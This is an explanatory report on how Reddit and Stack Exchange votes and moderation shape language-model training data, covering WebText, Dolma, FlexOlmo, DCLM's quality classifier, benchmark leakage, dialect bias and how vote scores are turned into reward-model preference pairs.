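Developers who take pretraining text directly from a forum often add their own filters to the forum's. They may drop every comment below a certain score and everything moderators have removed. The resulting corpus carries over the distortions in both the votes and the removals.

Most leading laboratories do not publish their rules for selecting forum text. Soldaini, Kinney and colleagues (2024) point out in *Dolma* that the companies behind GPT-4, PaLM 2 and Claude disclosed little or nothing about their training data, not even its size. Much of the public detail comes from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a research institute that releases its corpora and explains how it built them. Commercial laboratories may use stricter thresholds than Ai2, or none.

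### Web pages chosen by Reddit's voters

OpenAI set the precedent for selecting pretraining text by forum score in 2019 with GPT-2, an early language model. Its researchers wanted a large corpus cleaner than a general web crawl, but paying people to choose the pages would have cost too much. Instead, they collected pages linked from Reddit posts with at least 3 karma, which gave them 45 million links. After they removed duplicates and Wikipedia pages, the corpus, called WebText, held about 8 million documents. OpenAI did not release it, but outside researchers used the same rule to build an open copy, OpenWebText.

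A post starts with its author's automatic upvote, so it needs only two more upvotes than downvotes from other users to reach a score of 3. OpenAI's researchers took this score as a sign that people had found the link "interesting, educational, or just funny". But many voters were probably judging only the title, since most do not read the articles they vote on.

The rule also misses good pages that nobody noticed on Reddit. Reposting reduces this problem, because a page qualifies if any post linking to it reaches the threshold, whereas a comment is usually posted only once.

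WebText gave Reddit's voters influence over which text from across the web was selected for pretraining. That influence grew when developers began training quality classifiers on pages and answers that forum users had upvoted.

### Dolma's rules for Reddit comments

Dolma is an open corpus of about three trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). It includes about 377 million documents of text written on Reddit itself between December 2005 and March 2023, taken from Pushshift's archive. These contain 89 billion tokens, or 3% of the corpus. *Reddit moves to logged-in experience as AI eats search* (Fischer, 2026) reports that Reddit now has more than 27 billion posts and comments. Even allowing for growth since 2023, Dolma probably includes no more than a few per cent of what was on the site.

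Soldaini and colleagues applied these rules:

- A comment must have a score of at least 3. Posts that open a discussion have no minimum score.
- A comment must have at least 500 characters and an opening post at least 400. Neither can exceed 40,000.
- The corpus leaves out anything that its author deleted, that moderators removed, or that its author labelled "over 18".
- It also leaves out 26,123 subreddits that Reddit had banned or that carried adult content, including any where more than 10% of posts had an adult label.
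- Further filters drop duplicates, text that is not in English, documents containing personal details such as phone numbers, and sentences that a classifier rates as hateful or sexual.

Soldaini and colleagues say they use the score threshold because low-scoring comments are more likely to be deep in a thread and to lead to emotionally charged discussion. Neither reason means that these comments are less accurate or less well written. Deep replies score low partly because few people scroll down to them. They are also where people argue over details and correct one another. The researchers cite earlier studies and the precedent of WebText to support the threshold, but do not report comparing models trained with and without it.

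The threshold favors comments that many people see, as well as comments that people like. If 80% of voters would like a comment but only two people vote on it, it has a 64% chance of reaching 3, because both must upvote it. A comment that only 60% of voters would like, but that 50 people vote on, has about a 90% chance of reaching 3.

A friend's upvote can also determine whether a comment reaches a score of 3. If only one stranger votes on the comment, it cannot reach 3, but if a friend upvotes it too, it has an 80% chance, assuming 80% of voters like it.

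The length rule may remove more text than the score rule. Five hundred characters is about 85 words, and many useful comments are shorter, such as a one-sentence correction. The researchers set a lower minimum for opening posts because the ones they read seemed better than the comments.

Excluding whole subreddits can also remove opinions. Reddit banned r/The_Donald in 2020, so Dolma's list of banned subreddits probably includes it. If so, Dolma lacks much of what Trump supporters wrote to each other on Reddit, including civil and popular comments.

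Soldaini and colleagues acknowledge that the toxicity filter can add its own bias to the moderators' bias. They also say that "quality" is a poor name for what filters select, because the criteria are "inherently ideological".

Dolma stores every Reddit post and comment as a separate document. The researchers chose this format after training models with 1.2 billion parameters on three versions of the data. One kept everything separate, another joined the comments in a thread into a dialogue, and the last joined whole threads, including the opening post. The separate version gave the best results, perhaps because joining the pieces added artificial formatting.

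When each comment is a separate document, a model may train on a correction without the claim it corrects, and without any record of which comment answers which. The researchers' tests mostly covered science, common sense and reading comprehension, so they would not show whether a model had learned less about how people disagree.

### FlexOlmo's top comments and exam questions

In *FlexOlmo*, Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025) used the same archive differently. They designed a language model that several organisations can train together without sharing their private data. Each organisation trains its own part of the model and can withdraw it later. They used Reddit as an example of data that was no longer freely available.

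They prepared the Reddit text in three steps:

1. They joined each opening post to its highest-scoring top-level comment, meaning a direct reply to the post, and discarded all other comments. They left out removed, deleted and adult content and the same 26,123 subreddits as Dolma. They also dropped posts with images or video, and posts by accounts that were probably bots.
2. They looked for academic subreddits using questions adapted from the test set of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models that covers 57 subjects. For each question, a search program found the five most relevant Reddit documents. The researchers kept a subreddit if it supplied at least 20 different documents for one MMLU category, or at least 100 results overall. This left 151 subreddits.
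3. They had GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, rewrite the documents as multiple-choice questions in seven formats, such as filling in a blank or judging whether a statement is true. The instructions asked for academic questions only.

The published steps include no minimum score, so a comment with 1 point can enter the corpus if it has no rivals, while one with 900 points is dropped if a rival has 901. Early luck can therefore decide which comment is kept. If comments are like the popular images in GuessTheKarma, the top one may often be no better than the second.

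Shi and colleagues continued training a seven-billion-parameter model on half web text and half Reddit text, using either the original Reddit documents or the rewritten ones. Rewriting raised the MMLU score from 0.62 to 0.66, and the average on nine other multiple-choice tests from 0.74 to 0.76.

Both versions used the same 151 subreddits, so the choice of subreddits does not explain the difference, but the format might. The researchers modelled their seven question types on MMLU's, so the model may have become better at answering that kind of question without learning more facts. They also used MMLU's test questions to help choose the subreddits, which could raise both MMLU scores above what the model would get on an unfamiliar exam.

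### Six comments under both sets of rules

Imagine that someone on a physics subreddit asks how aeroplane wings produce lift, in a post of 450 characters. The post gets six comments:

| Comment | Replies to | Score | Characters | In Dolma? | In FlexOlmo? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: air above the wing travels farther, so it speeds up to rejoin the air below | Post | 240 | 900 | Yes | Yes |
| B: the wing pushes air down, and the air pushes the wing up | Post | 60 | 800 | Yes | No, A scored higher |
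| C: a joke about paper planes | A | 310 | 90 | No, too short | No, not a direct reply to the post |
| D: a correction of A, posted two days later | A | 2 | 700 | No, score too low | No, not a direct reply to the post |
| E: an argument that schools should stop teaching the subject | Post | −8 | 650 | No, score too low | No, A scored higher |
| F: an explanation that a moderator removed because it cited no source | Post | 45 | 600 | No, removed | No, removed |

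Comment A repeats a common mistake. The air above a wing reaches the back edge before the air below, and the two do not have to rejoin. But A came early and sounds convincing, so it has the highest score of any direct reply to the post.

Dolma's rules keep the post, A and B as three separate documents. A model would train on one wrong explanation and one better one, with nothing to connect them. D, the late correction, needed one more upvote to be kept, but few people were still reading the thread when it appeared. Even with that upvote, Dolma would have stored D separately from the comment it corrects.

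FlexOlmo's rules keep only the post and A. They exclude D, however many upvotes it has, because it replies to another comment. GPT-4o mini might then write a quiz question with A's mistake as the correct answer. It might notice the error, but the published example of its instructions is for converting the information in the text, not for checking it.

Both sets of rules exclude comment E. Its score would be just as low if it were abusive or nonsensical, so the rules cannot distinguish an unpopular opinion from a bad comment. Even if FlexOlmo had kept E, the instruction to write only academic questions might have removed the opinion.

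Whether F enters the corpus depends on when Pushshift copied it. If Pushshift copied F before the moderator removed it, the archive may still hold the full text, with no sign of the later removal. A very early copy would probably fail Dolma's score threshold, because few people would have voted yet. Removed comments are most likely to get through if they had gained a few votes when Pushshift copied them and moderators removed them later. A corpus can therefore contain some text that moderators rejected, even when its developers discard everything marked as removed.

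### Reddit flashcards in Olmo 3

Ai2 used similar quiz questions to train Olmo 3, a family of open models. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes a dataset called "Reddit To Flashcards", which Ai2 added during midtraining, a shorter stage after the main pretraining that uses more carefully selected text. The 101 million flashcards averaged about 58 tokens each and supplied 5.9 billion of the 100 billion tokens in the midtraining mix.

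That is only about 0.1% of the text used to train the smaller Olmo 3 model, whose main pretraining covered 5.93 trillion tokens. But developers use midtraining to strengthen particular abilities, so text used at that stage may matter more than its volume suggests.

The method closely matches FlexOlmo's. In both cases, Ai2 chose academic subreddits, paired posts with comments, and had GPT-4o mini turn them into multiple-choice questions in seven formats. Several researchers worked on both projects, but the description of the flashcards does not mention FlexOlmo and presents the dataset as new. Ai2 had 21.6 billion tokens of flashcards available, more than twice the 9.9 billion tokens of Reddit text in FlexOlmo, so it probably extended the earlier work.

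Nor does the description explain how Ai2 chose the comment in each pair. If it followed FlexOlmo, votes decided which comment became a flashcard.

Ai2 tested the flashcards in a short training run on equal parts flashcards and web text. The model scored 3 points higher on MMLU than a model trained on web text alone, and more than 2 points higher on a group of multiple-choice tests outside science and mathematics. This is good evidence that the flashcards help with exams, but it doesn't show that votes helped to choose better text.

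Another dataset in the same mix suggests that the question format produced much of the gain. It consists of questions that a language model generated from ordinary web pages, without using forum votes. It raised results on the same group of non-science tests by 1.9 points, compared with training on web pages that a classifier had placed in the top 5% for quality. The two gains have different baselines, so they are not directly comparable. A better test would compare flashcards made from top-scoring comments with flashcards made from randomly chosen comments in the same threads.

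Rewriting forum text as flashcards also removes most of what is distinctive about a forum. Commenters may write that they are unsure or that other people disagree, and a flashcard with one correct answer leaves this out.

### Who can still get forum text

A change in Reddit's policy in 2023 ended free downloads of the data behind Dolma and FlexOlmo, as Shi and colleagues note.

Reddit tightened access further in October 2026, when it announced that most of the site would gradually move behind a login, partly to stop companies from copying it. Fischer reports that tests would begin outside the United States and that people arriving from a search engine or a shared link would still see the linked page.

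Company staff quoted in *Reddit Is Further Locking Itself Down* (Heer, 2026) said Reddit would stop supporting RSS feeds, which let software follow new posts, on November 13, 2026. They said the remaining public access to Reddit's API, which programs use to request posts and scores, would end in March 2027. Apps and bots can apply to move to a platform that Reddit controls. These changes will make it harder for independent researchers to record posts before moderators remove them, and so to check what a corpus leaves out.

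Companies can also pay forums for their text. Reddit signed a licence with Google in 2024, reportedly for $60 million a year, and one with OpenAI later that year. In the third quarter of 2026, Reddit earned $48 million, about 5% of its revenue, from sources other than advertising, including these licences.

In July 2026, Reddit was considering whether to renew its licensing agreement with Google, because AI answers in Google's search results were reducing the number of visitors to Reddit, according to Qué!'s *Reddit se replantea su acuerdo millonario con Google* (2026). A few days later, Reddit reported its results without announcing any new licences, and its shares fell 21% (The Straits Times' *Reddit stock rout on lack of AI deals* (2026)).

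OpenAI said in 2024 that it would use Reddit's Data API, which normally supplies each post's score with its text, so companies that license the data probably receive scores. The contracts are not public, so outsiders cannot tell whether these companies also receive separate counts of upvotes and downvotes, or the time of each vote. Such records would let a developer correct for some of the effects of early votes.

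Reddit has also sued companies it accuses of taking its text without a licence. It sued Anthropic, the developer of Claude, in June 2025, and Anthropic said it disagreed with the claims. In October 2025, Reddit sued the AI search company Perplexity and three data-collection firms, alleging that they obtained Reddit content by copying Google's search results.

Stack Overflow announced partnerships with Google and OpenAI in 2024. The contracts, like Reddit's, are private. The licence on Stack Overflow's data dumps allows reuse, but that year the company began asking people who download them to agree not to train large language models on them. The older dumps, which include scores, still circulate widely.

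### Posts written by machines

Another problem is that language models wrote some of the newer forum text. Stack Overflow banned ChatGPT-generated answers in December 2022, days after ChatGPT's release, because many looked plausible but were wrong. A score threshold offers little protection against such answers, since many voters cannot check them.

Sun and colleagues used detection software to estimate how much text on three sites was machine-written. Between January 2022 and October 2024, the share rose from about 2% to 37% on the publishing site Medium and to 39% on the question-and-answer site Quora. On Reddit, it rose only from 1.3% to 2.5%. ChatGPT did not exist at the start of that period, so most of the early detections were probably false alarms, and the real share on Reddit in 2024 may have been closer to 1%. But detectors miss some machine-written text, especially if someone has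 edited it. The share on Reddit may also have risen since 2024.

An experiment by researchers at the University of Zurich showed that Reddit users readily upvote such text when they think a person wrote it. The subreddit r/changemyview invites people to post an opinion and award a "delta" to anyone who changes their mind. From late 2024 to early 2025, the researchers used language models to post more than 1,700 comments there without telling its members. Some comments used false identities, such as a trauma counsellor's. In total, the comments earned more than 100 deltas and more than 10,000 upvotes, an average of about six upvotes each. Many would therefore probably have passed Dolma's threshold.

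The subreddit's moderators made the experiment public in April 2025 and objected that nobody had consented to it. The researchers later decided not to publish their results. The experiment had no control group of human comments posted under the same conditions, so the vote totals do not show that machine-written comments do better than human ones.

Filters for bots would probably not have caught these accounts. Shi and colleagues took their list of likely bots from a website that ranks them, and such a list works best for bots that people already recognise. Dolma's Reddit text contains few comments from chatbots because it ends four months after ChatGPT's release. Developers who license newer posts cannot rely on an early cutoff date to keep such comments out.

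## How upvoted answers train filters for the rest of the web

Most web pages have no votes, and paying people to grade billions of them would be too expensive. A quality classifier instead learns from a small number of judgments and scores every page. If its examples of good text include upvoted forum answers, the forum's voters help decide which recipes, news stories and physics notes a language model is trained on.

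*DataComp-LM* (DCLM; Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024) describes the best-documented example. DCLM is a contest to prepare the best training data. Contestants train the same models with the same code, so only the text differs.

### From Reddit answers to a training corpus

Li and colleagues began with 240 trillion tokens from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They used only pages collected before 2023, partly to avoid text written by language models. They removed spam with fixed rules, took out duplicates, and then filtered the remaining pages with a classifier:

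1. They collected 200,000 good examples. Half came from OpenHermes 2.5, a synthetic set of instructions and answers based partly on the output of OpenAI's models. The other half came from r/explainlikeimfive, or ELI5. They joined each question to its highest-scoring answer, choosing the longest if there was a tie. The question needed a score of at least 0, the answer at least 5, and the thread at least three comments.
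2. They added 200,000 ordinary examples, drawn at random from web pages that had already passed the spam rules.
3. They trained fastText, a small and very fast text classifier, to tell the two groups apart.
4. They scored every page and kept the top 10%.

The resulting corpus, DCLM-Baseline, has 3.8 trillion tokens in about 3.2 billion documents, or roughly 32,000 for every Reddit answer among the good examples. A seven-billion-parameter model trained mostly on this corpus scored 64% on the MMLU exam. Meta's Llama 3 8B scored 66% but took 6.6 times as much computation to train.

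### What the classifier measures

This fastText classifier uses only the words on a page and the pairs of neighbouring words. Each word or pair has a weight, which is positive if it is more typical of the good examples and negative if it is more typical of the ordinary ones. If m is the average weight on a page, then:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−m))

Shum, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Data Selection*, extracted the weights of single words from DCLM's released classifier. "Why" has a weight of 672, "Answer:" 620 and "ELI5" 419. "Edit:", which Reddit users type when they amend a post, has 566. A 500-word page has about 1,000 words and word pairs, so adding one "Answer:" raises the average weight by about 0.62, which would raise a score of 0.50 to 0.65.

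"Comment" (−466) and "Posted" (−450) are among the most negative words, and they often come from the buttons and labels around a text. The Reddit examples contained only a question and an answer, so the classifier may partly be separating clean text from the clutter of web pages. Li and colleagues knew of this risk. They had extracted the ordinary examples with a program that removes more of the clutter, which they thought might have helped.

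A filter that scores text by word weights can barely distinguish true claims from false ones. In the aeroplane thread described earlier, the popular wrong explanation and the better one use much the same vocabulary, so they would get similar scores.

The ordinary examples were web pages rather than downvoted answers, so the classifier learned to distinguish popular Reddit answers from web pages, not from unpopular Reddit answers. Votes determined which answer was used from each thread and, through the low minimum scores, which threads were included. If Li and colleagues had used the second-highest-scoring answers instead, most of the classifier's weights would probably have been similar.

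For the same reason, herding probably does less harm here than when a developer trains directly on the top comments. A lucky early vote may put the wrong answer first in one thread, but such luck largely averages out over 100,000 threads, unlike a preference that most voters share, such as a liking for simple explanations.

### Comparing sets of good examples

Li and colleagues trained several versions of the classifier, each with a different set of good examples. For each version, they kept the top 10% of pages and trained a seven-billion-parameter model on 138 billion tokens. They compared the models on CORE, the average of 22 tests, rescaled so that random guessing scores 0 and a perfect result scores 100. MMLU is a separate test on which random guessing scores 25.

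| Good examples | CORE | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| OpenHermes 2.5 and ELI5 | 41.0 | 29.2 |
| Wikipedia, OpenWebText2 and books, similar to GPT-3's filter | 37.5 | 24.4 |
| Wikipedia | 35.7 | 27.0 |
| OpenWebText2 | 34.7 | 25.0 |
| No classifier | 38.3 | 25.4 |

The last row comes from a separate comparison with the same training settings. It suggests that filtering by likeness to Wikipedia or OpenWebText2 did worse on CORE than using no classifier. The GPT-3-style mix scored only 0.8 points below the unfiltered result, a gap that could be due to chance, since Li and colleagues were unable to repeat many runs.

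Reddit users' votes also selected the pages in OpenWebText2, which follows WebText's karma rule, but it produced the lowest CORE score in the table. Selection by votes is therefore not enough to make a good set of examples. OpenWebText2 contains web pages that Reddit users linked to, while ELI5 contains answers they wrote.

Li and colleagues' published comparison of filters does not show how much the ELI5 answers contributed, because it includes no classifier trained on ELI5 alone or OpenHermes alone. The whole gain could have come from OpenHermes, the synthetic half, or from the format that the two halves share. *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026) describes this format as instructions and question-and-answer text rather than encyclopedic or book-style prose. Many of the CORE tests are also in question form, so a filter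 that selects text in this format may give a model an advantage on them.

It also doesn't show whether the votes helped. Testing that would require training a classifier on randomly chosen ELI5 answers and keeping everything else the same. If that classifier did as well, the forum's contribution would be its style of writing, and the votes would hardly matter.

Stricter filtering also raised the CORE score, from 38.7 when the filter kept the top 20% of pages to 39.8 at 15% and 41.0 at 10%.

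### Good training text and human judgment

Li and colleagues tested whether a filter works better the more closely it matches people's opinions of a page. They asked 16 AI students and professors to mark 499 random documents as good or bad for training a language model. Three people judged each document, and they agreed with one another 71% of the time on average.

The researchers then measured how often each filter scored a good document above a bad one. The best and worst fastText filters both did so about 73% of the time, although the models trained on their selections differed in quality. AskLLM, a filter that uses a language model to judge whether a page would be useful, did so about 82% of the time. Yet models trained on its selection scored about 28.5 on CORE, compared with more than 31 for several fastText filters.

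So DCLM's filter didn't succeed by matching these people's judgments. They may have been poor judges of what helps a model, or, as Li and colleagues guess, their choices may have lacked variety. Either way, a high score from the classifier is weak evidence that people would think a page is good.

Nor does a successful filter necessarily select text that resembles its good examples. Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, studied this with several sets of examples, including a mix of OpenHermes and ELI5. An ideal classifier gives a page the score:

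score = g / (g + w)

Here g is how common that kind of page is among the good examples, and w is how common it is on the web. Suppose one kind makes up 4% of the good examples and 2% of the web, while another makes up 1% and 0.1%. The first kind scores 0.67 and the second scores 0.91. The classifier ranks the second kind higher, even though it is less common among the good examples, because it is so rare on the web.

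Nait Saada and colleagues trained small models on increasingly strict selections. With the OpenHermes and ELI5 mix, stricter filtering generally improved results on a school science test. But the models got better at predicting the good examples only up to a point, and then got worse. The researchers conclude that these filters work largely by removing bad pages.

This makes the taste of Reddit's voters seem less important, since many clean sets of examples could help remove the same junk. But the choice of examples still mattered in DCLM's comparison, where CORE scores differed by 6.3 points between the best and worst sets, even though all of them contained fairly clean text. Nait Saada and colleagues also used a different classifier and smaller models, so their results may not fully apply to DCLM's filter.

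### Which pages get through

Filtering web text with DCLM's classifier raises the share that comes from forums. Shum and colleagues applied the classifier to a sample of web text and measured each site's share of the characters in the top-scoring 10%. Physics Forums supplied 0.59%, Stack Exchange's mathematics site 0.56%, Reddit 0.53%, Stack Overflow 0.46% and Hacker News 0.31%. None of these sites was among the 15 largest in a random sample, where the fifteenth supplied 0.06%, so Reddit's share rose at least eightfold.

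Upvoted answers from one forum thus bring in pages from other forums, each with its own voters and moderators. But those five, Slashdot, and two more Stack Exchange sites together supplied only about 3.6% of the selected text.

Developers who use this filter may also have less reason to add forum text separately. In a test with a smaller model, Li and colleagues replaced a third of DCLM-Baseline with Stack Exchange, Wikipedia, books, scientific papers and code. The CORE score fell from 31.1 to 29.9, but the same additions raised scores for three less carefully filtered corpora.

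The selected pages were also shorter, averaging about 2,500 characters, compared with 3,500 in the random sample. Forum answers tend to be short, which may explain part of the difference. Shum and colleagues also found a technical cause that can affect any fastText filter. fastText adds an end marker to every document and gives it a weight like any other word. Because fastText averages the weights, the marker counts for more in a short document. If its weight is positive, short pages score higher whatever they contain. Shum and colleagues set this weight to zero in their own classifier but did not measure how much it affected DCLM's.

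The filter also gives high scores to text that looks like an exam. For *GAPERON*, a report on a family of French and English language models, Godey, Antoun and colleagues (2025) hid 35 test questions with their answers among 99,965 web documents and ranked all 100,000 with four classifiers. DCLM's classifier put every hidden question from MMLU and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, in the top 5%.

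Test questions sometimes leak onto the web, and a model that has read the answers will get an inflated score. If a developer keeps only the top 5% of pages and these include all the leaked questions, the questions' share of the corpus rises about twentyfold. At DCLM's threshold of 10%, it would rise tenfold.

Godey and colleagues also searched the training data of two earlier generations of Ai2's models. They found the exact wording of 24% of MMLU's questions in OLMo 2's data, which Ai2 had filtered with DCLM's classifier, and 1% in the original OLMo's data. These figures are rough estimates. The search missed some leaked questions because the web copies were formatted differently, and it wrongly counted some generic questions as leaked, such as "Which of the following statements is true?" The two datasets probably also differed in ways other than this filtering.

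Leaked test questions do not seem to explain DCLM's good results. When Li and colleagues removed passages that matched MMLU questions and trained a new model, the MMLU score rose slightly, from 51.8 to 52.7. Their search may have missed reworded questions. A model can also do better on exams because it has read many other pages written like exam questions, and removing leaked questions would not change that.

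### Olmo 3 repeats the best pages

Developers still use the same examples. Ai2's *Olmo 3* report describes a new fastText classifier for the main pretraining stage, trained on OpenHermes 2.5, ELI5, WildChat and UltraChat. WildChat contains real users' conversations with ChatGPT, and UltraChat contains conversations generated by a language model. Adding these chatbot conversations probably reduces the influence of Reddit's voters and increases that of chatbot prose.

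Ai2 sorted web pages into 24 topics and ranked the pages within each topic by quality score, so a short story was ranked against other literature instead of physics notes. This kept the quality scores from determining the balance of topics. Ai2 set that balance by training many small models on different mixes and predicting which mix would do best on its tests. The chosen mix had a much larger share of science and software than the web does.

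Ai2 set a separate schedule for each topic. The higher a page's score, the more times it could appear in the training data, up to a limit of seven. In the report's example, the lowest-scoring 40% of the text is left out and the top 5% appears seven times.

Suppose a developer needs 250 billion tokens from a pool of one trillion. A simple filter would keep the top quarter and use each page once. The developer could instead use the top 5% three times, for 150 billion tokens, and the next 10% once, for the other 100 billion. Ai2 found that repeating the best pages in this way worked better than a simple cutoff when data were limited. It also gives the classifier more influence, because the top 5% now supplies 60% of the training tokens, compared with 20% under the simple filter.

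### Filters trained without votes

Other developers have combined DCLM's classifier with different ones or replaced it. *GneissWeb* (2025) uses it alongside a classifier trained on synthetic text and on pages that a language model rated educational. *Blu-WERP (Web Extraction and Refinement Pipeline)* (2025) compares a filter based on OpenHermes and ELI5 with one trained on the highest-scoring pages in its own corpus.

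The best-known alternative is FineWeb-Edu's classifier, which was trained on a language model's grades of how educational pages are. *GneissWeb* uses similar labels for its second classifier. *Nemotron-CC* (2024) compares FineWeb-Edu's classifier with a DCLM-based one. Of the documents that at least one of them rated as high quality, both chose only about 10%. The DCLM-based classifier alone chose 54.4%, and FineWeb-Edu's alone chose 35.4%. The choice of high-quality pages therefore depends heavily on the examples or grades used to train the filter. *Nemotron-CC* combines three classifiers to keep a wider range of pages.

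Some of the preferences described above also appear in filters that use no votes. FineWeb-Edu's classifier also ranked the hidden test questions high, though less consistently than DCLM's. The pages it selected were long, averaging about 5,100 characters. According to Godey and colleagues, Wettig and colleagues, whose WebOrganizer tool sorts pages by topic and format, found that much of FineWeb-Edu's success came from favouring subjects that suit the usual tests.

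Godey and colleagues trained a classifier on a language model's ratings of text for accuracy, clarity, grammar and general usefulness. It did not push test questions up the ranking. Models trained on the text it selected did worse on standard tests than most models of similar size, but another language model tended to rate their writing higher. The researchers also made other unusual training choices, so the filter may not explain all of this. Still, the filter that leads to the best test scores may not be the best one for writing.

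Shum and colleagues trained a fastText classifier called PreSelect without using votes or ratings. They took six Llama models whose order on standard tests they already knew, and measured how well each one predicted a given document. A document's score is the share of the 15 possible pairs of models in which the model that did better on the tests also predicted the document better. For training, they used about 200,000 documents with the highest scores as good examples and about 200,000 with the lowest as bad ones.

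One-billion-parameter models trained on text chosen by PreSelect averaged 40.3% on 15 tests, compared with 38.8% for text chosen by DCLM's classifier and 37.2% for a random selection. PreSelect also beat DCLM's classifier on average with three-billion-parameter models. Shum and colleagues used test results to choose their examples, so the method is partly fitted to tests like these. But the results show a developer can match DCLM's filter without a forum's votes, at least for models this small.

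### Dialects and social groups

A filter that scores vocabulary can also favour the people who use that vocabulary. *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022), by Gururangan and colleagues, provides the clearest evidence about a filter trained partly on vote-selected text. They rebuilt the filter that OpenAI used for GPT-3, whose examples of good text included WebText, Wikipedia and books, and applied it to articles from American high-school newspapers. The filter was more likely to rate articles as high quality if they came from larger schools or from wealthier, better-educated and more urban areas. Its scores did not correspond to measures of factual accuracy or literary merit.

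The good examples came from several sources, so the study does not show how much of this bias came from Reddit's voters. Wikipedia and published books also have a fairly formal style.

DCLM's classifier may behave differently, because ELI5 answers are more conversational than an encyclopedia. Li and colleagues tested their finished model for social bias but did not check whose pages the filter had dropped. On tests of stereotyping and toxic output, the model did about as well as Llama and Mistral models of similar size. It was worse at recognising toxic comments, getting 53% right compared with 74% for Llama 3 8B. These results are weak evidence about the filter, because a model can avoid stereotypes even if its training data contain hardly any text by some groups.

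Two studies of a wider range of filters suggest what such a check might find. *AboutMe* (Lucy and colleagues, 2024) applied ten filters to 10.3 million web pages on which people or organisations describe themselves. Some quality classifiers in effect filtered pages by topic, and some language detectors missed English written in certain parts of the world. The study predates DCLM's classifier, so it did not test it.

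*Data Caricatures* (2025), by Deas and colleagues, found that African American English made up between 0.007% and 0.18% of the documents in 12 open training corpora, far less than its speakers' share of the US population. Most of the automatic filters in the study were more likely to keep text in mainstream white American English. Some of these filters had no connection to forum votes, so replacing the upvoted examples would not be enough to remove the pattern.

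## How votes are turned into preference pairs

Forum votes can also supply the preference pairs that train reward models. But voters usually judge one answer at a time, so developers need a rule that turns two answers' scores into a preference label. The rule they choose determines which distortions in the votes reach the model.

### The Bradley-Terry model

Most reward models use a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each answer a number r, its reward, and makes the chance that people prefer A to B depend only on the difference between the two rewards:

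P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

Equal rewards give a chance of 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 2 gives 88%. During training, the model assigns a reward to both answers in a pair, and a loss measures how badly those rewards fit the label:

loss = log(1 + e^(r_loser − r_winner))

The loss is 0.13 if the winner's reward is 2 higher than the loser's, 0.69 if the rewards are equal, and 2.13 if the winner's reward is 2 lower. Training adjusts the model to minimize the average loss.

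Adding 10 to the reward of every answer to a question does not change the result of either formula. The model therefore cannot learn from pairs whether all the answers to a question are good or all are bad. This is partly an advantage with forum votes. In *Dialogue Response Ranking Training with Large-Scale Human Feedback Data*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2020) point out that a dull comment in a popular thread can get more votes than an interesting one in a quiet subreddit. Comparing comments only within a thread removes that difference in audience.

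Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, show that the difference in rewards between two answers equals the log-odds that one is labelled better than the other, given the question and both answers. If answers like A win 80% of their pairs against answers like B, the best-fitting difference is log(0.8/0.2), or 1.39. The model learns which texts win under the developer's labelling rule, whatever the reason.

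### Quality, predictable bias and luck

Suppose the logarithm of an answer's score is the sum of a quality q and a bias b. Quality means how well the answer would do if every reader saw it and judged it alone, so it measures appeal to voters, not truth. Bias covers everything else that affects the score, such as early posting, a high place on the page, herding and the author's reputation. The sum describes the logarithm better than the score itself because extra readers multiply an answer's votes. Taking logarithms of positive scores doesn't change which answer scores higher.

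A reward model sees only the text. The bias therefore needs splitting into f, the average bias of answers with such a text, and e, the luck that the text does not reveal. Answer A wins the pair if q_A + f_A + e_A is larger than q_B + f_B + e_B. Rearranged, A wins if:

e_B − e_A < D, where D = (q_A + f_A) − (q_B + f_B)

If the difference in luck follows a logistic distribution, a bell-shaped curve much like the normal one, with spread τ, then:

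P(A wins) = 1 / (1 + e^(−D/τ))

This has the same form as the Bradley-Terry formula, so the rewards that fit best satisfy:

r_A − r_B = D/τ

The model learns quality plus predictable bias, and luck shrinks the differences it learns. Suppose A is better than B by 1 and neither has any predictable bias. A wins 88% of the time if luck has a spread of 0.5, but only 62% of the time if the spread is 2. At the larger spread, a developer would need roughly ten times as many pairs to distinguish A's win rate from chance.

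More data can average out luck, but not predictable bias. If B's text has features that usually add 1.5 points of extra bias, D falls from 1 to −0.5. The model then learns to prefer the worse answer, and more pairs make that error more certain.

The text of a post can reflect biases in its votes. People who answer quickly tend to write less, so an advantage for early answers can look like a preference for short ones. An experienced author may have both a recognisable style and a reputation that attracts votes. Some Reddit users edit a comment to thank people for their upvotes, so the text shows that it scored well.

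The labels depend only on the sum of q and f, so no number of votes can separate the two. Separating them requires an experiment or other information, such as the order in which people posted. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar describe a related problem with features that nearly always occur together. If almost every thorough answer is also long, a model needs a lot of data to learn whether people want thoroughness or length.

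They also warn about hidden differences between the people who judge. In their example, medical experts ask more specialised questions than other users, get answers full of jargon, and like those answers. A model trained on everyone's choices may learn to favour jargon in general. Forum users choose which threads to read, so the people voting on a technical answer probably like technical answers.

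In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects the label but is missing from the model's input. An answer's time of posting is hidden context. They prove that if the effect of hidden context is random, independent and equally variable for every answer, the model still ranks answers by their average value under mild conditions. In the derivation above, that average is q + f.

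Luck may affect some answers' scores more than others, however. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the model in general ranks answers by their Borda count, which is the average chance of beating another answer. For example, a kind of joke might score 1,000 in half the threads where people try it and 2 in the rest. Its average score would be 501, but it would win only about half its pairs. A plain answer that always scores 50 might win 70% of its pairs, and would then get the higher reward. The proofs assume that pairs are drawn at random from all possible pairs, which is not true of most forum datasets.

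### Anthropic's forum pairs

Anthropic made an early and influential set of forum pairs in 2021. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) used it for an intermediate stage of training. The model learned first from millions of public pairs, then from a much smaller set of comparisons made for the purpose. The forum labels gave the model a starting point that later training could correct.

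For Stack Exchange, the researchers converted each answer's votes into a new score:

new score = log₂(1 + upvotes), rounded to the nearest whole number, plus 1 if the asker accepted the answer

Answers with a negative vote total got a new score of −1, so "upvotes" must mean upvotes minus downvotes. For each question, the researchers sampled two answers with different scores and labelled the higher-scoring one as better. They skipped questions where every answer had the same score. This produced 5.8 million training pairs.

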